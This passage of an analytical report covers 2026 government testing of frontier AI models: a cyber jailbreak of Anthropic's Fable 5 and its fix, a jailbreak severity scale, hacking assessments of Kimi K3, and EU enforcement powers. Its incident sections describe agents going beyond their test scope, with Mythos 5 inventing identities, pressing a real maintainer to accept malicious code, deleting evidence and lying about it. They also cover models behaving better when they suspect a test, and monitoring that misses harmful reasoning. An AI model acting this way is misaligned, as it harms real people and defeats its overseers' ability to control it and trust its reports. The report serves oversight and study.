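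Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The US official who spoke to Axios said they wanted to prove that the company had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. CAISI and the NSA judged the changes not good enough, and Anthropic made more.

If this account is right, government testers had more influence over the repair than in the earlier cases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although UK AISI had not been able to check the final safeguards, but Anthropic could not bring Fable 5 back until officials were satisfied with the fix.

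Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which removed the licence requirement for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Approving a short list of users was easier than showing that a public model would resist misuse by anyone.

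Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 on the behaviour described in Amazon's report and said it blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own account, and Anthropic did not say whether CAISI had measured the 99 percent figure or only formed a general opinion.

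As Anthropic worded it, CAISI's praise also covered the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had bypassed. This is compatible with the official's account, since safeguards can be strong in general and still have a gap. But the praise weakens the argument that the gap justified withdrawing the model.

The 99 percent figure applies to one technique. Anthropic gave no rate for variants of it and did not say how many cases it had tried or how much they differed. CAISI's experiments on agent hijacking had shown that such a figure can be misleading, because a model that resisted known attacks well was vulnerable to new ones. Even if only 1 percent of attempts got through, a patient attacker could keep trying. Anthropic said that what got through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make this less worrying.

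The figure also doesn't cover harmless requests. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged more of them during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how many. If Amazon's examples were ordinary defensive work, as the company maintained, some of what the classifier reliably blocks is work customers should be able to do.

A blocked request normally goes to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. A user might therefore get much the same answer for the examples in Amazon's report. The fix is more useful for vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 can find, but Anthropic published no separate result for those.

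### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick announced the withdrawal on 30 June and cited BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His letter to Anthropic said the company had agreed to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious activity involving the two models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models, as reported by Baran (2026) in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

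Anthropic committed to giving chosen agencies earlier access to new models that significantly advance abilities important to national security, along with the models' safeguards and help from its technical staff. It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them independently. It will also provide computing power for government testing and set up teams for joint research.

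Anthropic was already doing some of this with the government. The promise to share fixes is probably the most valuable part, because the process often fails at retesting. Anthropic did not commit to delaying a model's release until the agencies had finished testing, so a test could still be incomplete at launch, as UK AISI's was.

The commitments are voluntary, but the government can now back them with a credible threat. Kessler told the House committee that companies know BIS has "tools" to limit their models if they don't follow the path in the executive order. This gives CAISI some influence, although it still can't order such limits itself. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of open rules that apply to all.

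Anthropic made these promises to the American government, not the British one. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), the company did not let UK AISI test its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release.

### A severity scale for cyber jailbreaks

The dispute had lasted so long partly because developers and officials had no common way to say how bad a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

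| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers far beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same method works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | A person with little skill at using language models can turn it into a working attack |
| Discoverability | The method is public or easy to find |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

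That last rule would have decided the score for Amazon's finding. By Anthropic's account, other models could do the same work, so the jailbreak would have scored CJS-0 for zero gain. If officials were right that it opened the model's full abilities, it would have scored near the top. Both sides could have used the scale and still differed by four levels because they disagreed about the first criterion.

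The score also depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same result today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects it. This makes sense for judging the extra harm from one jailbreak, but it also means that jailbreaks of Anthropic's models will score lower whenever another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even if attackers as a whole have become more dangerous.

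CNAS proposed similar criteria in June but assigned the scoring to CAISI and the NSA. They would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on models from across the industry and judge the severity. This would deal better with a case like Amazon's, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to call the jailbreak minor and the officials who had withdrawn the model had a reason to call it serious. It would work best if CAISI could publish its judgement.

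Anthropic has since used similar language about a successor, Fable 5.1. Its system card reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, but this does not rule out less serious ones.

### A new way to report jailbreaks

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive security reports, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. AI Frontiers noted that researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement to take part, unlike in Anthropic's bounty programme for flaws related to biological and similar weapons. Someone who finds a flaw can therefore also warn a government institute or another developer whose model may share it.

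The programme would not have prevented the events of June, since Amazon already had a direct channel to Anthropic and had used it. It is more useful to independent researchers, who can now report a cyber jailbreak to Anthropic without giving up the right to discuss it elsewhere.

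## Kimi K3: flaws in an open-weight model

The Commerce Department could force Claude Fable 5 offline because Anthropic controlled access to it, but nobody can do that to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, the files that make up the model, by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking abilities on 23 July, which left Moonshot about four days to change the weights before publishing them.

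### Testing without permission

CAISI usually tests Chinese open-weight models by downloading the weights and running them on cloud servers it controls. For its report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI used neither Z.ai's service nor DeepSeek's. A developer can't set conditions on such a test, watch it, or punish the testers by withholding its next model. The testers also get the same files as everyone else, so they avoid the kind of faulty test version that kept UK AISI from checking OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5.

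K3 was harder to test because its weights were not yet public. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that K3's "hosting setup" limited them to a selective set of tests, so they presumably used a hosted version. UK AISI planned to test K3 again after the weights came out, but by late October it had posted no results on its blog.

The institutes need less help from the developer of an open-weight model, but the developer can do less about the flaws they find. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, points out that the developer can't monitor or ban users once the weights are public.

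Jailbreaks matter less for open-weight models, since an attacker with the weights can remove the refusal training instead of finding a way around it. So CAISI described its jailbreak tests on GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### What the joint assessment found

The institutes gave K3 two kinds of task. The first, ExploitBench, is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into an attack, and it earns partial credit for each stage it reaches. The second, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

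| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws turned into a full takeover | 0 of 41 | no figure | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in the network attack | 17 on average | 11 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | no figure | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best |

Shen (2026) reported the American average for ExploitBench in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and noted that the institutes did not name the American models. GLM-5.2 had scored slightly lower in CAISI's own report six days earlier. The institutes did not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the ranking.

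The most worrying result is that K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten tries. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the rate is 10 percent, ten attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). Attempts are also cheap. UK AISI estimated that a run of the same length with GLM-5.2 cost $46. But a real attack would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

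K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations during the tests, and the institutes did not mention needing a jailbreak. They also published no refusal rate and no results for openly malicious requests. GLM-5.2 had refused most requests of that kind but never refused the longer technical tasks. K3 may behave the same way, or it may have hardly any safeguards against hacking.

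The assessment doesn't show how K3's safeguards compare with American ones either, because the American models again ran without their outer safeguards, including the classifiers that ordinary customers would have encountered. K3 lacks those classifiers when people run it themselves.

Since the weights came out, other testers have been able to check K3. The security firm Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but solved no tasks in the firm's hardest set. These findings agree well with the institutes' results. In August another firm, Frontier Security, reported that K3 had broken out of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done similar things.

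### CAISI's earlier tests of Chinese models

K3 was the fifth Chinese release on which CAISI published a report. Only some of the reports cover security flaws.

| Published | Models | Tests of safeguards or hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Jailbreaks and agent hijacking |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | None |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Jailbreaks and agent hijacking |
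| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Whether safeguards stopped hacking tasks |

In September 2025, CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions than agents running on the American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

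These figures are out of date, since DeepSeek has released several newer models. They also don't describe Chinese models in general, because GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried in 2026. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) doesn't show whether DeepSeek has improved on these figures, because it covers only abilities and cost. It put V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied about two months.

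CAISI also ran the DeepSeek models from their weights in 2025, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* pointed out. For GLM-5.2, CAISI explained that the American models had the safeguards their customers would encounter, including classifiers, while the Chinese models had only their own training. It warned that tests through the developers' services might give different results, especially on security. The comparison is therefore useful to a company choosing between an American service and a model it would run itself, but it is weaker evidence of which developer trained its model better.

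### Whether the institutes told the developers

The joint assessment does not mention any advance notice to Moonshot, and Moonshot does not appear to have responded publicly. The same is true of the 2025 evaluation and DeepSeek. The institutes may have contacted both companies privately, but Moonshot could have had at most a week's notice because the assessment appeared seven days after K3. Anthropic and OpenAI had at least six weeks' notice before UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

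Moonshot published K3's weights after the assessment, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot did respond to the general concern three months later, when it introduced K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had removed hacking-related data from the model's training and aimed not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

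Moonshot did not credit the institutes with this change, and it had other reasons to make it. K3's escape had attracted attention in August, the White House had accused the company of using banned chips, and a week before the launch China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

The change also had less effect than the announcement might suggest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of attacks on real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent. The filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 that the model would otherwise have shown. Someone with the weights might also be able to restore what it removed. In October the AI Security Institute reported that data filtering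 worked well in open-weight protein models but that its effects might not survive further training. K3.1 Pro is very different from those models but could well have a similar weakness.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Delay is the one strong control that the developer of an open-weight model has. The article also suggested that the alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat, citing K3's failure to take over the target in any of the 41 tasks. That was a fair reading of the July results, but K3.1 Pro's much higher score in October suggests that it won't stay true for long.

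### Who else can act

Since the developer can't repair the copies, the people who run the copies have to protect them. A hosting company, which runs the model on its servers for paying customers, can add classifiers, monitor requests and ban accounts. These measures protect against misuse by its customers but not by a criminal with a private copy.

Hosts don't always take on this job. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department, notes that Microsoft once said it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, and leaves customers to assess the risks. Amazon and Google have never publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model.

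Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can offer K3 commercially. Moonshot could use these agreements to require safeguards, though nobody has reported that it does, and a criminal would ignore the licence.

Businesses that build on the model need different information. Suppose the publisher of detective novels runs K3 on its own servers as an agent that answers readers' emails. It needs to know whether an email could hijack the agent and make it send out the unpublished last chapter of a novel. It has little reason to fear that its own staff will use K3 to attack a network. The K3 assessment has no hijacking results, so the publisher would have to test for hijacking itself and limit what the agent can reach. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*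 similarly warned that organisations running GLM-5.2 must provide their own access controls, monitoring and red-teaming.

Governments can keep a model away from sensitive work. By 2025 the US Navy and several states had barred DeepSeek from government devices, according to the State of Tennessee's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment*. K3 started a wider US debate about banning Chinese open-weight models, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). The Commerce Department could use its programme for foreign technology to forbid American companies to host them. That would reduce ordinary use but would not remove copies already downloaded. In the letter released in August by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Representative Ro Khanna quoted the finding about K3's safeguards and asked Commerce how it would prevent incidents with future Chinese models.

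Defenders can also use the time before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Companies therefore have less time to fix their systems after a closed model gains a new ability, before anyone can run a model with the same ability and no safeguards.

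### The charge of unequal treatment

American developers often learn of flaws in private and have time to fix them, while Chinese developers seem to learn of them when everyone else does. Critics can reasonably suspect that this difference has more to do with trade than with safety. CAISI's duties include both helping American companies and looking for weaknesses in foreign models. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed "American AI dominates". But CAISI itself acknowledged that its measurement methods had limitations and said it was not asserting that any model was superior, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

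Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objected that the evaluation counted downloads of DeepSeek's models while warning of national security risks, as if running a private copy were the same as using DeepSeek's service. He is right that the two differ, because a private copy sends no data to China. But a model's tendency to obey planted instructions is in its weights, so an agent that gives a user's password to an attacker will also do so on an American server.

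The charge fits UK AISI much less well. Just Security argues that the imbalance used to run the other way, since the institute's published assessments covered only American systems until 2026 and K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment. The institute has also criticised American models by name, reporting in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. CAISI published hijacking results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025, but it has apparently published no report on an American model since the White House told it to stop in June 2026.

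Defenders of the practice can reply that closed models can be fixed before a flaw becomes known. If OpenAI repairs its safeguards, every customer gets the repair at once, so a few weeks of secrecy can prevent harm. Once an open-weight model is out, secrecy mainly keeps its users from protecting themselves. Publishing the K3 finding also gave attackers little help, because they could send the model a harmful request and see that it doesn't refuse.

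This is a good reason to treat open and closed models differently, but not Chinese and American ones. For closed models, it justifies only delaying publication until the developer has fixed the flaw. It also doesn't explain why Moonshot should get no warning. The company still controlled K3's weights when the assessment appeared, and it could have improved the hosted version even after releasing them.

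An American open-weight model would be a good test of CAISI's motives. CAISI included OpenAI's gpt-oss in the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, but only for comparison. It has published no separate report on the flaws of gpt-oss, although OpenAI can't recall copies of that model either.

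## The July 2026 incident in UK AISI's own tests

On 28 July 2026, five days after UK AISI published its assessment of Kimi K3, its security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network. The institute was measuring how well AI agents could attack simulated networks, but some of the agents had targeted real people and organisations on the internet, although nobody had told them to. UK AISI published an account of its failure a week later.

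### What the agents did

UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a range and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions that the testers had not authorised.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
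| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in about 21 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3 percent. These rates are rough because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing platform GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left. OpenAI (2026) wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused a login token from another company's agent, so its one bad run might not have happened without an earlier one.

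In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the test. The project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and the agent invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, another GitHub user publicly identified the malware. The agent then removed the evidence, claimed it had included the code by accident and posted more fake endorsements. A maintainer refused the change.

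OpenAI's model opened accounts with outside services and exposed a server containing attack material to the internet. The server did not work as intended, and OpenAI reported no evidence that any real system had contacted it.

UK AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, though it admitted that in several cases alert people, rather than technical barriers, had narrowly prevented it. It had never seen an agent deceive real people this seriously without being prompted to.

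### Why the test made it possible

The agents did not break out of their test environment. UK AISI had given them open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. Both choices were standard in its cyber tests.

The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet or tell them not to deceive people. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* reported that the prompt had forbidden what OpenAI's model did online. OpenAI's post does not support this, as it says the actions fell outside the boundary UK AISI intended but that UK AISI had not spelled out the rules for using the internet. The difference matters because an agent that ignores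 a clear ban is more worrying than one that makes bad use of a gap in its instructions.

UK AISI had also made a mistake in a number of runs, where the prompt wrongly implied that an agent could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. The institute thought nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

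The most serious criticism of the set-up is that the cyber ranges lacked the fine-grained controls on internet access that UK AISI, by its own account, already had in all its other evaluations. An agent practising hacking can do more damage online than one answering questions about biology. UK AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models to keep the tests realistic, and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

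UK AISI stressed that the public cannot buy these models in the configuration it tested. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* pointed out that Project Glasswing partners also use Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers, so UK AISI's point is only partly reassuring for that model.

### Who learned of it and when

UK AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. Later that day it cut off all access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery and one day before it told the public. When the report came out, Anthropic was still trying to get more details from the institute, Reuters reported.

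The delay probably did little harm to the two developers, since the tests had stopped and neither company had an urgent repair to make. An early warning about what UK AISI had seen would have been more useful to others running these models with internet access that week. On 29 July, the security firm Irregular told OpenAI about a separate incident in which a model had attacked a real website during one of its tests.

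UK AISI informed GitHub before publication, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. Together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users Mythos 5 had interacted with. UK AISI also contacted other affected parties.

The 35-page technical report lists the 19 actions, describes parts of the models' reasoning and discusses five possible contributing factors. The institute had reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages. It did not name the open-source project. This protects the maintainers, and the public loses little by the omission.

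UK AISI usually says much less about the flaws it finds, and often leaves the first account to the developer. It had less reason for secrecy here, because the failure was its own and the report did not give attackers a way past anyone's safeguards. It also could not have kept the incident fully secret, since the malicious code was on a public website where a stranger had already recognised it. But the institute did not have to disclose that it had misconfigured its prompts and been slow to reassess internet access.

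OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents in July, and the European Commission later asked them about those incidents. Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful models. That theory doesn't explain UK AISI's report well, because the institute sells no models and the report embarrassed it.

### How the developers responded

Anthropic confirmed that its agent had created the fake identities. It thanked UK AISI and promised its own investigation. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic also called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects of those testers on isolation, monitoring and reporting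 incidents.

Both responses focused on how people test models. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that studies AI's abilities and dangers, instead told Reuters that the deception suggested Anthropic did not have "as good a handle on their models as they think". He has a point, because open internet access explains how Mythos 5 reached the maintainer but not why it lied.

### What the October analyses concluded

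UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. UK AISI's, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined the incident as a failure of alignment (how reliably a model acts as intended and respects its limits). During the attack, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think they were, the attack was closer to an honest mistake.

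The team tested this by editing the model's summary of its work. An agent on a long task periodically writes such a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Starting from each version, they let the model continue in a simulation without internet access and separately asked it questions about the maintainer.

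With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task with all 16, it kept attacking in all 25 trials. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

That last result suggests that a clear prohibition in July would have helped a great deal, since one stopped most of the attacks in the simulation. But it would not have been enough on its own, because three in 25 is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 31 percent, which is far too high when the target is a real person.

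The researchers also examined Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. They identified 15 kinds of invalid justification across the models they tested, and all of them supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. For example, Mythos 5 often took the use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many real programmers use them. In some answers, it treated dates in 2026 as proof that the environment was artificial, although the year was 2026.

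Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they don't know the details of Anthropic's training. They also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives the models' behaviour.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5's actions in nine runs had affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quoted the company calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate this, which makes the admission more credible. But the two teams had discussed their findings while they worked, so their agreement is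 somewhat weaker evidence than two separate confirmations would be.

Anthropic had already found a similar bias in its own incidents, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. Anthropic said in September that in four earlier cases its testing partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Claude's behavior was more excusable in those cases than in UK AISI's test, where internet access was intentional.

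Anthropic also concluded that its monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of those cases, because the model's written reasoning justified what it did. This is a problem for any safeguard that depends on reading a model's reasoning.

### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. In each, the model had already failed at the assigned task and could try to attack an unrelated outsider instead.

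| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (%) | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
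| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

Given the last column, GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might have gone further if the attack had been easier. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in about three quarters of its runs.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. UK AISI says it can't tell. Its caution seems justified, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises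 a test would produce the same figures.

GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet, though attacking outsiders broke its instructions in the simulation too.

### Why a patch would not have fixed it

A developer can retrain a classifier to block a jailbreak, but the July exercise was legitimate, so nobody had sent Mythos 5 a request it should have refused.

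Suppose the publisher of detective novels tests an agent by asking it to find a murderer's name in a mock archive. The agent gets stuck, writes to the real novelist under three false names and tries to trick her into sending the last chapter. Blocking questions about the murderer wouldn't help, because the publisher itself asked the question. The publisher could forbid false names, but the agent might then try something else nobody thought to forbid.

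Anthropic can train later models differently, and anyone running an agent can limit what it can access. The closest thing to a retest is a broad set of simulated situations like UK AISI's, which becomes less informative as models get better at recognising simulations.

### Criticism and changes at UK AISI

Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" while running models with their safety filters off. This holds the institute responsible, which is fair for the open internet access and the missing instructions. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, quoted Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as warning that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough". UK AISI had relied on detection alone, and its alert came from general security monitoring up to three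 days after the first unsanctioned actions.

After the incident, The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether anyone had contacted law enforcement about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main law against hacking. It received no immediate answer. A private company might face closer scrutiny if its agent did the same.

UK AISI said in August that testers would have to justify internet access each time. It began building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checking that agents can solve each task as intended. It also started scanning about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour.

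By October, Anthropic reported that open internet access was no longer standard in UK AISI's cyber tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) rightly requires the new environments to prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute had described its security changes and the remaining work in a post on 1 October.

Tighter controls could lead UK AISI to underestimate how dangerous a model is, because an agent that can't freely download tools may do worse than a criminal using the same model. Allowing approved downloads while blocking messages to strangers would avoid much of this problem, but it takes more work to set up than switching the internet on or off.

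UK AISI is also sharing the transcripts for independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models and investigates incidents. METR neither ran the July tests nor built the models, so it is better placed than UK AISI or Anthropic to judge how much each is to blame.

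## The EU AI Office and its legal powers over developers

UK AISI could test Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 only because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed. The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that UK AISI and CAISI lack. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, test its model without its consent, require it to fix or withdraw the model, and fine it if it doesn't comply.

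So far the Commission appears to have used only the first of these powers. The powers may also apply too late to replace the institutes' testing, because much of the EU AI Act covers a model only once it is on the market.

### What developers must do

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The text of the law on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page gives the developers of these models four duties:

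- to test the model, including by attacking it, and document the tests
- to assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for neglecting them.

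Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents, but not every jailbreak. They must also document their adversarial testing, and the Commission can ask for the documents. A developer's records might include reports from UK AISI, so a flaw the institute disclosed privately could reach the AI Office. The confidentiality terms of the voluntary agreements might complicate such a request, but they probably couldn't override the law.

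### From a request to a fine

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Requests to several developers |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Request fixes, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| 101 | Fine the developer | None |

Developers risk fines if they don't comply with these requests. Under the European Commission's *Article 101* text, the maximum fine for giving misleading information, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure is 3 percent of a developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase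 the fine.

The European Commission's *Article 92* text lets the AI Office carry out a compulsory evaluation of a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The main example of a reason to investigate is an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that the Commission appointed in June 2026. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

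Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the developer's own employees can access when it evaluates a model. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI extensive access in 2025, but neither company reported handing over weights.

The developer must also make sure that no technical limits seriously impede the evaluation. This rule would have helped UK AISI when OpenAI gave it a faulty version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. The AI Office could set a deadline for a working version and fine the developer for missing it.

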